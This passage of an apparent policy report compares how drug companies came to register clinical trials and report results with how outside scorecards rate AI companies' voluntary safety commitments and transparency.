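| Universities, foundations and others | 196 | 273 | 4,825 | 5,696 | 10,007 |
| US federal agencies | 8,199 | 8,688 | 9,796 | 10,101 | 11,683 |

Before September 2005, the registry received about 30 new studies a week. During 2006, after the backlog had cleared, it grew by more than 200 a week. Companies added over 3,500 interventional trials that year, about twice as many as they had registered in total by January 2005.

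Much of the growth in company registrations came from studies that the 1997 law did not cover. Company studies outside the FDA's investigational-drug process rose from 77 in May to 1,348 in October. Those inside the process rose from 2,010 to 3,516, and some of these were probably trials that companies should have registered years earlier. A National Cancer Institute official said that submissions of cancer trials had risen about tenfold between April and September, and cancer is one of the serious diseases that the law covered.

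These numbers are not compliance rates, because nobody had a full list of the world's trials. Zarin and colleagues could show that the registry held far more trials than before, but not what share was still missing.

### Entries with little in them

A company could register its trials and still reveal very little. Zarin and colleagues checked the fields for the drug's name and the primary outcome, which mattered most to anyone looking for hidden or altered results.

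The 1997 law required companies to name the treatment but did not specify how informative the name had to be. By May 2005, Merck had entered a phrase such as "investigational drug" for 120 of its 132 drug and vaccine trials. Only four companies, including Merck, did this, and the rest gave a drug name or a serial number. By October, Merck had corrected all but one of its old entries, mostly by adding the drug's name.

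The registry's rules let companies leave the primary outcome field blank, although the editors required it. Companies filled it in for 76% of the 2,670 interventional trials they added between May and October, but the rate varied greatly between companies.

| Company | Drug trials without a specific drug name, May 2005 | The same, October 2005 | New trials with a primary outcome entered |
|---|---|---|---|
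| Merck | 91% | Under 1% | 20% |
| GlaxoSmithKline | 51% | 21% | 95% |
| Pfizer | 29% | 11% | 99% |
| Lilly | 3% | 1% | 89% |
| Novartis | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Novartis added 239 trials, more than any other large drug company, but gave the primary outcome for only eight of them. Pfizer almost always gave the outcome but was still creating entries that didn't name the drug. These companies are hard to classify as simply open or secretive because each seems to have had its own view of which details were too valuable to share.

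A filled field could also be nearly useless. Zarin and colleagues graded 657 outcome entries from the ten largest companies. Only 31% gave both a specific measure and a time, such as deaths from any cause within 30 days. Another 17% were as vague as "clinical response" or "tolerability". One person did the grading, so these shares are slightly uncertain. These companies had also left the field blank for about a third of their new trials, so only around a fifth of those trials had an outcome precise enough to hold the companies to.

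Suppose a company registers "severity of symptoms of schizophrenia" as its outcome. It could measure symptoms on three scales at four different times, then publish whichever of the 12 results looks best. An editor who checked the article against the registry would find no contradiction.

### Sorting out the causes

The lawsuit, the Vioxx withdrawal and bad publicity all came too early to explain the spike by themselves. Vedantam's article naming Forest and GlaxoSmithKline appeared in July 2004, the Paxil settlement followed in August and Merck withdrew Vioxx in September. But by May 2005 companies had registered only 2,064 interventional trials, and they registered more than that in the next five months. The suit also appears to have had a limited effect on registration, since GlaxoSmithKline had left 47 of its 53 vague entries uncorrected more than a year after settling.

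The growing threat of a law is a more plausible explanation. The National Academies' *Current Registry Activities* counted 55 bills in 20 states and several more in Congress. Some federal proposals included fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to MDedge, a medical news publisher. But none of the federal bills had passed, so they gave companies no reason to register in the second week of September rather than in June or December.

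Universities are the most useful comparison with drug companies. The number of interventional trials registered by universities, foundations and similar bodies rose nearly eighteenfold, from 273 to 4,825, while the number registered by companies slightly more than doubled. Universities had not sold Paxil or Vioxx or signed the drug industry's pledges, but they did need to publish in journals. More than half of the trials they added took place outside the United States, mostly beyond the reach of American legislators and New York's attorney general. Federal agencies, which had already registered most of their trials, increased their registrations by only 13%.

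Some researchers registered their trials late. *Calcium Supplementation Increases Blood Creatinine Concentration in a Randomized Controlled Trial* reports that ethics boards began approving the university study in August 2003. The researchers registered it on September 7, 2005, six days before the deadline. They write that this was when they first learned they could register it.

The comparison is limited because academics' careers depend on publication more directly than a drug company's sales do. The surge at universities shows that the journals' rule was powerful, but it doesn't show how much of the companies' smaller increase the rule caused.

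The effect of the industry's own pledge is the hardest to separate from the other causes. The pledge, a joint position of January 2005, used the journal editors' dates, so companies would have registered trials in the same weeks whether they were keeping their promise or protecting their right to publish. According to the National Academies, the industry developed the position partly in response to the editors. The pledge may have helped by turning the editors' demand into company policy, but it is poor evidence that companies would have acted without that demand.

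The editors' list included the primary outcome, but the pledge's minimum list did not. Most companies gave a primary outcome in their entries, at least in vague terms, which suggests that they were trying to satisfy the editors. Novartis's entries look more like those of a company following the pledge.

The registry's rules were also changing. Until October 2004 it accepted only federally funded trials and those under an investigational new drug application, according to *ClinicalTrials.gov; A Report to the Board of Scientific Counselors* (Zarin, Bergeris and colleagues, 2005). Part of the jump from 77 to 1,348 was therefore possible only because the registry had begun accepting other trials. That change was not enough by itself, though, because the count was still 77 seven months later. Until June 2005 the registry also required more detail about these other trials, including the primary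 outcome, and some sponsors objected that this exposed commercial secrets. The registry made the outcome optional just before the jump, and nobody can tell how many companies were waiting for that.

No one can fully separate the effect of the scandals from that of the journals' rule. The Paxil case helped make hidden trials a public issue in the same summer that the editors were preparing their announcement. Without it, the editors might have acted later or met more resistance, and companies might have looked for ways around the rule. The rule is the best explanation for the timing and much of the size of the increase in registration, but the lawsuit and the threat of law probably helped the rule succeed.

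### What happened after the deadline

The simplest fault, the lack of a meaningful drug name, had nearly disappeared by early 2007. Fewer than 20 of the registry's 23,367 drug trials still had it, and Zarin and colleagues had seen no new vague entries for six months. Companies filled in the primary outcome for 88% of the trials they registered from January 2006, up from 76% in the summer of 2005. The registry planned a new form with separate boxes for the outcome measure and its timing, so that companies could no longer leave one out by accident.

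Registration remained far from complete. The Rheumatologist describes a later study by Miller and colleagues of new drugs from the 20 drug companies with the highest market value. The study covered 318 trials with almost 100,000 participants. For a typical drug, companies had properly registered only 57% of the trials. Inexperience is unlikely to explain the shortfall, because these were large companies whose drugs had won FDA approval.

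Late registration defeats much of the purpose, because a company or university that registers after seeing its data can enter whichever outcome turned out well. The registry dates each entry and publicly archives every change, so an editor who checks can see whether researchers registered late or changed the outcome partway through the trial. Such checks matter because researchers often switched outcomes before registration became common.

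Some journals still accept late registration. *Comparing different techniques of uterine artery occlusion during laparoscopic myomectomy*, an Egyptian trial of fibroid surgery published in 2026, states that it was registered retrospectively. An ethics committee approved the trial in October 2024, and the researchers submitted it to the registry in December 2025. They say they changed no outcomes after enrollment began, which may well be true, but readers can't confirm it from the registry. One article can't show how often journals accept late registration, but it does show that a trial can miss the editors' condition and still be published two decades after the rule took effect.

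Editors have a reason to accept trials that were registered late. If a journal rejects an important one, it loses the article, and patients may lose useful evidence. But researchers who expect exceptions have less reason to register on time.

### When an outside gatekeeper works

An outside gatekeeper without legal power can change companies' conduct only if it controls something they need. Drug companies want doctors to read about successful trials in journals they trust, so journals had leverage when they made registration a condition of publication. The FDA had more leverage because it can keep a drug off the market, but Congress had not tied registration to that power. An AI company can announce a new model on its own website, so a gatekeeper for AI would have to control something other than publication.

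The condition also has to be easy to check. In a few minutes, an editor can look up a trial number and compare the registration date with the date of the first enrollment. Judging whether "glucose regulation" is a precise enough outcome takes expertise and can lead to disputes. In 2005, companies complied most readily where compliance was easiest to check. They registered thousands of trials, soon fixed most of the missing drug names, and were slowest to give precise outcomes.

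Finally, rival gatekeepers have to adopt the same rule. If only the *Lancet* had required registration, a company with an unregistered trial could have gone to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the *Lancet* would have lost good articles. By acting together, the editors removed most of that risk, and many other journals soon followed. The *British Medical Journal* did not fully join them in 2004, but it objected to treating ClinicalTrials.gov as the only suitable registry, so a company that wanted to avoid registering at all would have gained little by submitting there.

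## Whether trial results were published, and how missing results are counted

Once a trial is in a public registry, outsiders can check whether its results were published. Researchers have found that drug companies leave many trials unreported, and that universities and government agencies leave even more. PhRMA's members have promised since 2002 to communicate results, and a US law passed in 2007 requires sponsors to post them for many trials. Many results were still missing under both the promise and the law, though how many depends on how researchers count them.

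### How to count missing results

The basic method has four steps:

1. List the trials in a registry.
2. Keep those that have finished and whose results are due.
3. Search for the results.
4. Divide the number of trials with results by the number due.

In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) started with all 316,342 trials that were in the US registry on September 16, 2019. They removed 294,817 that the reporting law didn't cover, 16,650 whose results were not yet due and 666 with official permission to delay reporting. That left 4,209 trials, just over 1% of the registry. Sponsors had posted results for 2,686 of them, or 63.8%.

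So many registered trials drop out of the count because the law is narrow. It excludes phase I drug trials, observational studies and trials of behavioral treatments, among others, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. Whether to count such trials can affect the reporting rate more than any other choice, so a critic and a company could quote very different rates that are both accurate. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* covers 811 finished trials of one class of diabetes drugs, of which 287 (35%) had results in the registry. The law applied to only 124 of the 811, and 110 of those (89%) had results.

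Counting only trials of approved drugs usually gives a high publication rate, because a company has good reason to publicize a medicine it sells. Suppose a company publishes nine of its ten trials of an approved drug and three of its ten trials of a drug that failed. Its rate is 90% if only the approved drug's trials are counted, but 60% if all twenty are. RAPS's *Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026), which counts only approved drugs, reports that companies had completed the follow-up studies they owed the FDA for nearly nine in ten of the drugs it covers, and that the vast majority of those results were public. Companies also publish some results late. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that the average time to posting exceeded the law's one-year limit across 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and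 2024.

Applying the deadline makes a similar difference to the reporting rate. Of the 4,209 trials that DeVito and colleagues counted, only 40.9% had results within the year the law allows. Many of the rest were not very late, since the median time to submission was 424 days, 59 more than the limit. It is a matter of judgment whether a result two months late counts as missing, so it helps to report both the share of trials with results on time and the share with results at any time.

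The last choice is where to search for results. TrialsTracker, an automated tool from 2016, searches ClinicalTrials.gov and PubMed, a database of medical articles. It matches an article to a trial only if the PubMed record includes the trial's registration number, and it misses results that a company posts on its own website. *Commitments by the biopharmaceutical industry to clinical trial transparency* (Baronikova, Purvis and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison between the tool and an earlier manual search of the same 2,562 trials. The two methods differed on 879 trials, about a third, but most of the differences canceled out. The manual search found results for 64% of the trials and the tool for 60%. TrialsTracker is therefore reasonable for estimating the publication rate across thousands of trials, but it is poor evidence that a company failed to publish a particular trial. The manual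 search covered academic medical centers, so the tool may undercount company results by more.

None of these counts can include a trial that nobody registered. The ethicist Jennifer Miller leads the Good Pharma Scorecard, which ranks large drug companies. It starts from the trials listed in the FDA's approval files for new drugs, so Miller and colleagues could identify trials that companies had failed to register properly. But it leaves out drugs that never reached the market. Baronikova and colleagues note that Miller's group found higher disclosure rates for new drugs than their own study found for company trials in general.

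### What trade-group members said and did

Baronikova and colleagues compared what companies said about disclosure with what they disclosed. Between December 2017 and January 2018, one of them searched the websites of the 50 largest drug companies by sales. Of the 30 companies that belonged to PhRMA, EFPIA or both, 26 had a public statement committing them to disclose trial data, while none of the other 20 had one.

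The statements were often incomplete. Only 16 of the 30 members mentioned all five of the joint data-sharing commitments that took effect in 2014. The search found the public certificate that the commitments call for on only 21 members' websites, though it may have missed some. Internal policies were more common than public statements. Baronikova and colleagues cite a 2017 *BMJ* audit by Goldacre and others, in which 96% of 25 leading companies had a policy of sharing summary results in articles or a registry.

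TrialsTracker's data on actual disclosure cover 29,377 phase II to IV trials that ended between 2006 and April 2015. The tool includes only sponsors with more than 30 such trials and gives each trial at least two years to report. It found results for 74% of the 9,511 trials run by companies and 46% of the 19,866 run by universities, government agencies and other institutions. Among the largest companies, the rate was 77% for 25 trade-group members and 67% for five non-members.

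The ten-point difference between members and non-members is weak evidence that the promises worked. The five non-members had only 394 trials in total, so disclosing about 38 more would have closed the gap, and one or two companies could account for all of it. Companies that join a trade group may also have been more open or better organized to begin with.

The timing doesn't suggest that the 2014 commitments raised disclosure either. Companies' disclosure rate stayed at around 80% for several years up to 2014, with a peak of 83% for trials that ended in 2012. It then dipped slightly, perhaps only because some journal articles had not yet been published, but it did not visibly jump when the commitments took effect. The clearest increase, for both companies and other sponsors, came among trials that ended in 2007 and 2008, as the US law made reporting a legal duty. PhRMA's earlier promises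 had been in place for years by then.

Some of that increase may have come from more articles including the registration number that TrialsTracker looks for, rather than from more trials being published. Trials that ended in 2006 had often begun before the journals required registration, so their articles were less likely to include the number.

All six researchers worked for Shire, a drug company that is now part of Takeda, or Oxford PharmaGenesis, a communications firm that serves drug companies. This is a reason for caution about their recommendation that the trade groups' principles serve as "an example of best practice" for everyone else. It gives little reason to doubt the disclosure counts, because those come from a public tool that outsiders built.

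### What happened under the 2007 law

The 2007 law required sponsors to post a summary of a trial's results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the last data on its primary outcome. It covered most drug and medical device trials that were past phase I and had a US connection. The 1997 registration law had no penalty, but the 2007 law allowed fines of up to $10,000 a day.

*Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues, 2015) was the first large count of how many trials covered by the law had posted results. The registry did not record whether the law applied to a trial, so Anderson and colleagues used an algorithm to identify 13,327 trials that were very probably covered and had ended between January 2008 and August 2012. Sponsors had posted results for only 13.4% of these trials within a year, and for 38.3% by September 2013. *Clinical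 Trial Sponsors Fail to Report Results to Participants, Public* (Duke Health, 2015) gives the rates by type of funder. The last column of the table below comes from a smaller sample that Anderson and colleagues reviewed more closely.

| Who funded the trial | Results within one year | Results by five years | Law did not require results (sample) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 17% | 41.5% | 45% |
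| NIH | 8.1% | 38.9% | 6% |
| Universities and other government bodies | 5.7% | 27.7% | 9% |

The last column affects the companies' rate far more than the NIH's. If all the results the companies posted came from trials that had to report, their five-year rate would rise from 41.5% to about 75%. The same adjustment would raise the NIH's rate only from 38.9% to 41%. The companies' true rate is probably lower than 75%, because they also posted results for some exempt trials. Even so, the first two columns alone make companies look much less compliant than they were.

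A federal rule that took effect in January 2017, almost ten years after the law, made missing results easier to count. It defined which trials are covered, using specific fields in the registry, and it held sponsors legally responsible for keeping their entries accurate. If a trial appears overdue because the company's own entry is wrong, the company is responsible for the error.

DeVito and colleagues made the first full count of trial reporting under the new rule. Of the 4,209 trials that were due, 1,523 had no results and another 964 reported late. The on-time rate stopped improving in July 2018, only six months after the first trials came due. The US government's own trials had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4%. DeVito and colleagues checked only the registry, where the law requires sponsors to post, so some of the missing results may be in journals.

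Europe's record was similar. The European Commission required sponsors to post results for all trials on the EU's register within 12 months of completion, and set December 2016 as the final date for compliance. Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018), in *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, checked 7,274 trials and found that 49.5% had complied, with companies again doing better than other sponsors.

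### Fines that nobody has paid

The FDA enforces the reporting law in three steps. It first sends a Pre-Notice, a letter describing a possible violation. If the sponsor doesn't respond adequately, the agency can issue a Notice of Noncompliance, a formal finding that the sponsor broke the law. A sponsor that has not corrected the problem 30 days later may face a fine.

By 2019 the maximum fine had risen with inflation to $12,103 a day, or about $4.4 million for a trial whose results stay missing for a year. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised more than $4 billion by September 2019, but they found no public record of any enforcement action under the 2017 rule. When they raised the matter with the FDA in 2018, an official replied that the goal was "voluntary compliance with the law without having to resort to legal action" and that the agency would concentrate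 on riskier trials and repeat offenders.

The first formal notice followed in April 2021. By July 2026 the FDA's public list showed eight, addressed to five companies, two doctors and a foundation. None of the companies was one of the industry's largest, and the list showed no fines. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* counted 232 Pre-Notices between 2013 and April 2026, fewer than 20 a year.

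Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, petitioned the FDA to send at least 250 Pre-Notices a year and to fine sponsors that ignored formal notices. The FDA answered in February 2024 (FDA, 2024). According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency agreed to publish its Pre-Notices but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion over enforcement.

Two years later the agency tried a broader and gentler approach. On March 30, 2026, it sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results, again asking them to comply voluntarily. When the FDA (2026) announced this two weeks later, it also reported that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results in the registry.

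That 29.6% is the newest official figure, but it is hard to interpret. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the FDA didn't say which years it had examined or how many of the trials tested drugs and how many devices. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial results* (2026) cites an independent tracker's figure of 21.5%. TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting, blames the gap on a badly written law, because officials may have to search a trial's files to learn whether the law covers it.

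Either figure is better than the 36% that DeVito and colleagues found missing in 2019. Their group, now the Bennett Institute at Oxford, still tracks compliance with the law because, as *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* explains, the FDA doesn't do so publicly. But part of the improvement is due to time alone. A trial that was three months overdue in 2019 has had seven more years to report, so the share of trials with results can rise even if sponsors are no more punctual than before.

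Till Bruckner, the founder of TranspariMED, expects the messages to bring out hundreds of missing results, because similar nudges from European regulators have worked well. His group had suggested the idea to the FDA, so he is not a neutral judge. Christopher Morten, the law professor behind the petition, worried that the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive", and Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania said the agency should impose fines. The FDA told *Undark* magazine that automated email made the most of its existing resources, while formal action requires case-by-case review.

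The FDA has continued to send a small number of formal letters. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026), a news report, names Duchesnay and Addex Pharma as the latest recipients, in October 2026. The letter to Duchesnay refers only to "potential noncompliance", the wording of a first warning.

### What the law added to the promises

The diabetes-drug trials suggest that the law, despite its poor record, worked better than a voluntary commitment. Sponsors posted results for 89% of the trials the law covered but only 26% (177 of 687) of the others, even though the FDA had hardly ever gone beyond a warning letter.

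The law doesn't explain the entire difference. It mostly covers later trials with a US connection, which large companies often run and would be more likely to report anyway. The trials outside the law also include many run by universities, which never made the drug industry's promises. Still, a 63-point difference within one class of drugs is hard to explain unless the law had some effect.

Sponsors post some results that no law requires them to post. According to *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov for completed superiority randomized controlled trials*, nearly half of the studies with results in the registry seemed to be exempt from the legal requirement to post. The rate of voluntary posting could still be low, because many more trials are exempt than covered.

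There is little evidence from the years before the law, when the industry had made only voluntary commitments. *FDAAA legislation is working, but methodological flaws undermine the reliability of clinical trials* includes 44 trials that ended between 2002 and 2006, of which 28 (64%) were published. The sample is small, but the unpublished share, about a third, is close to the share of results DeVito and colleagues found missing from the registry in 2019, when the law had been in force for over a decade.

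Promises alone and a law whose fines went unused both left large gaps in the reporting of trial results, though the law's gaps were probably smaller for the trials it covered. We can't infer from either record what a law with regular fines would achieve. The reporting law is therefore a fair comparison for a voluntary commitment only if officials would enforce any law passed instead just as weakly.

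### Why companies report more often than universities

Companies have better reporting rates than universities in nearly every count, even though they are the sponsors most people suspect of hiding results. HealthDay's *Most Clinical Trial Results Not Reported on Time to Government* quotes PhRMA's Jeff Francer as encouraged by companies' strong rates relative to government-funded researchers. One common explanation is that companies have specialist compliance staff, and another is that they have more to lose.

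There is good evidence that organization matters. DeVito and colleagues used a regression to separate the effect of a sponsor's type from that of its size. Sponsors in the top quarter by number of registered trials had 17 times the odds of reporting results that those in the bottom quarter had. If small sponsors reported results for half of their trials, large ones would report about 94%. Companies had only 1.6 times the odds that universities and similar sponsors had. They had three times the odds of reporting on time, but size still mattered much more. A sponsor with hundreds of trials can afford to employ someone just to report results, whether it is a company or a university.

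In a 2018 survey cited in *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, only 43% of US academic organizations had a policy on registering trials, and 35% had one on reporting results. Anderson suggested that academics might not know about the law or might lack the resources to follow it. Universities and other non-commercial sponsors can achieve high disclosure rates, but few did in Baronikova and colleagues' data. The best disclosed 84% of its 418 trials, but only two of the 254 non-commercial sponsors reached 80%, compared with 27 of 69 companies.

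Staff can't be the whole explanation, because companies once did worse than the government. In 2002 government sponsors registered nearly twice the share of required cancer trials that companies did, even though large drug companies were not short of administrators. By 2019 the order had reversed, and government trials were the least likely of any group to have their results posted on time. The comparison is imperfect, since posting results takes more work than registering a trial and only 194 of the trials due in 2019 had government sponsors. But it suggests that companies had the capacity all along and began using it after the Paxil and Vioxx scandals, the journals' rule and the 2007 law gave them reasons to.

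Drug companies probably worried more about FDA approval for their next product and bad publicity among investors than about the fine, which nobody has paid. The FDA also said in 2018 that it would check trial reporting during its inspections. A professor whose trial failed faces little of this pressure and, as TranspariMED points out, gains no career benefit from writing up the results.

Both explanations account for on-time reporting better than for the trials that companies leave unreported. DeVito and colleagues found that companies were more likely to report results as the deadline approached, but once a trial was overdue, a company was more likely than a university to leave it unreported. Universities seem to be late more often because of neglect, and some of them report later. Some of the companies' missing trials may belong to small firms that ran out of money, and others may have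 results that a company would prefer nobody to see. We can't tell from the registry which are which.

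## How AI companies' promises have been scored

Researchers who check AI companies start from the companies' promises and search for public evidence that the companies kept them. Researchers looking for missing drug trial results can use a registry to see how many results there should be, but nobody keeps a complete list of AI models or of the tests companies run on them.

Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments is the most detailed check of this kind. It scores 16 companies on what they had published by December 31, 2024. Newer scorecards cover broader questions, and in 2026 a few outside reviewers also saw material that Anthropic had kept from the public.

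### Turning eight commitments into 480 judgments

The White House text included no test for whether a company had kept a commitment. Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question based on a phrase from the text. They drew seven indicators from the commitment on public reporting but only two from the one on rewarding outsiders who find flaws.

The team then collected what each company had published, including blog posts, research papers, safety policies and technical documentation. They also used an AI search tool to find anything they had missed. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis, so each company controlled the evidence for its own score. For indicators about a particular model, they looked only at the company's flagship, meaning its most prominent or capable one.

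Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, making 480 judgments each. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team discussed the rest. That agreement is weaker than it sounds, because two people answering yes-or-no questions at random would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the promises. For example, it is hard to decide what a company must do to have "protected children".

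Where the text was vague, the scoring team set a minimum standard. To get the point for empowering its trust and safety staff, a company had to name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection met that standard. The scoring team also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company's other conduct worked against it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

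### The scores at the end of 2024

OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%), but it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The average score was 53%, though Wang and colleagues reported 52% in the abstract they published in October 2025.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average, all companies | IBM |
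|---|---|---|---|
| Help users recognize AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% | 100% |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | 64% | 86% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% | 50% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% | 50% |
| Test models for dangers | 3 | 35% | 0% |
| Help address society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 67% |
| Reward outsiders who find flaws | 2 | 34% | 0% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | 0% |

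The 92% at the top of the table is misleading. Half the companies made no audio or image models, so they had nothing to label, and each received all four points automatically. Those 32 points were an eighth of all the points the 16 companies earned. If we leave out the questions that didn't apply, the companies earned 50% of the available points instead of 53%.

The two figures for model weights differ because Wang and colleagues report two scores for Palantir. Their text lists it among 11 companies that scored zero, which gives an average of 17%. Their detailed score table gives it full marks, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero. On either count, most companies had published nothing that the team accepted as evidence of how they protected their weights.

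The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, took the top six places. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies, a gap of about ten indicators. Roughly one of those ten comes from membership itself, because the team accepted the forum as a place where companies share information about risks. The forum has also published technical reports meant partly to help companies keep their promises. But its members include the developers of the best-known models, who were already doing much of this work. That is probably also why the earliest signatories scored higher.

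Some of the rarest points depended on a government being willing to take part. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with governments, because they had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models. The team did not count the contact companies had with officials when they sold to the government or testified to Congress.

### One company, two scores

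A company's total score depends on the weighting. IBM earned 16 of the 30 points, which gives it a score of 53% if every indicator counts equally. If every commitment counts equally, its score is 44%, the average of the eight percentages in the last column of the table.

The first method gives public reporting 23% of the total, because that commitment happened to produce seven indicators, and gives rewards for finding flaws only 7%. This favors IBM, which did well on reporting but earned no points for rewards, testing or protecting model weights. The second method gives each commitment 12.5%, so a long paragraph in the White House text doesn't count for more than a short one, but helping to solve society's problems counts as much as testing a model for dangers.

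The White House did not rank its commitments, so neither method is more faithful to the text. The choice of method also changes the order of the companies: Google leads Microsoft 77% to 73% when scored by indicator but trails it 72% to 74% when scored by commitment. Gaps of a few points between companies therefore don't mean much, but the gap between OpenAI and Apple is very large under either method.

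### What a zero means

A zero means that the team found no published evidence good enough to earn the point. The company may still have done the work privately, or published the evidence on a page that it later removed or that was hard to find. Even a point often means only that the company described a practice, without proof that anyone followed it.

When an AI company scores zero for detecting insider threats, outsiders don't know whether it has no program or has one it hasn't disclosed. The 17% score for protecting weights therefore measures what companies disclosed, and their actual security could have been much better or just as bad.

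The scores also can't show that the commitments caused anything, because nobody scored the same companies before July 2023 or a comparable group that never signed. The automated search included actions since the beginning of 2023, so a company could earn a point for something it did before making the promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether they did anything they would not have done anyway.

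Asking companies directly can fill some of the gaps, although they can omit awkward facts from a reply to a journalist as easily as from a blog post. For the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* contacted the seven original signatories, and all but Inflection replied. Wang and colleagues note that Heikkilä found more progress on testing and watermarking than on sharing information, which broadly matches their own findings.

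### Transparency fell after it had risen

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their models, whether or not they promised to. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, which range from the data used to train a model to the model's effects on the economy. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the index and the White House study, which borrowed the index's method.

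The average score on the index rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.7 in 2025. Some of the fall may be due to changes in the index. The team rewrote many of the indicators, added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, and had to research six companies itself because they had not prepared their own reports. But companies in both editions also did worse. Meta's score fell by 29 points, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14. Changes in scoring cannot explain why AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, no longer disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, as it had in 2024.

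The scoring itself seems to have caused much of the earlier rise. For the 2024 edition, the team asked companies to submit reports, and the companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Every company also scored in 2023 disclosed something new. This is better evidence of changed conduct than the White House scores, since the companies published the information in response to a specific request. However, it concerns only disclosure, and the 2025 results suggest that companies don't necessarily keep disclosing as much.

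IBM scored 95 on this index in 2025, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The five Frontier Model Forum members that Wan and colleagues scored all landed in the middle, although the forum's members took all the top places in the White House study. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to earn a high one. The two studies also measure different things. A company can publish a great deal about its training data and still have little to report on red-teaming, for which IBM received one of its zeros in 2024.

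### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest of the recent scorecards. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. It organized the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and current harms. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades.

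| Company | Overall grade, July 2026 | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The experts could give each indicator as much weight as they liked, so they could mark down a company whose polished policy would not restrain it, which is hard to do with yes-or-no scores. For example, the institute points out that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group, and that xAI has no procedure linking a breach of its risk thresholds to a decision about release. However, outsiders can't fully reconstruct a grade, because the institute keeps each expert's marks confidential. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, published a reason and a source for each of their 480 scores.

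Changes between editions are also hard to interpret. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C after the winter 2025 edition, but the institute had since added indicators on military use and serious incidents, and one new expert had joined the panel. xAI fell from D to F and, for the first time since the first edition, did not answer the institute's survey. Its fall may reflect the missing survey response, worse conduct, or both, and the grade does not separate the two.

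A company can also get an F without breaking a promise, because most of the indicators concern good practice in general, whether or not the company promised it. Conversely, a company's compliance rate can rise while its conduct gets worse if it weakens its promises, because weaker promises are easier to keep. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026), which covered the index, led with the finding that four leading companies had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development.

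### Who is tracking the Seoul commitments

By late 2025, eight of the 20 Seoul signatories had not published the safety framework they had promised for that February, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The Seoul commitments are only one of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators, so its overall grades don't measure compliance with them.

Its findings do show that not every signatory has met the deadline. Z.ai, which signed in Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu, had not published a framework by the summer of 2026. The institute also urged Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full one. Z.ai still got a higher grade for safety frameworks, a D- to Mistral's F, because the experts gave it some credit for the Chinese regulations it operates under. That credit may be fair in judging the company's safety, but it makes the grade a poor guide to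 whether the company kept its promise.

Other trackers rate the quality of the frameworks. SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates how well each one identifies risks, sets measurable limits, provides safeguards and assigns responsibility. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, then had its own panel assign the grades, so the two sets of ratings are not independent. Two more trackers, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, are projects of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman. The institute noted in July 2026 that he had last updated them in September 2025. Companies revise their frameworks more often than that, and a tracker that depends on one volunteer or a single grant can fall behind.

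### Reviewers who saw private material

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has gone further than the scorecards by reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, which set out the company's evidence that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers biological weapons, the automation of AI research, and misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions.

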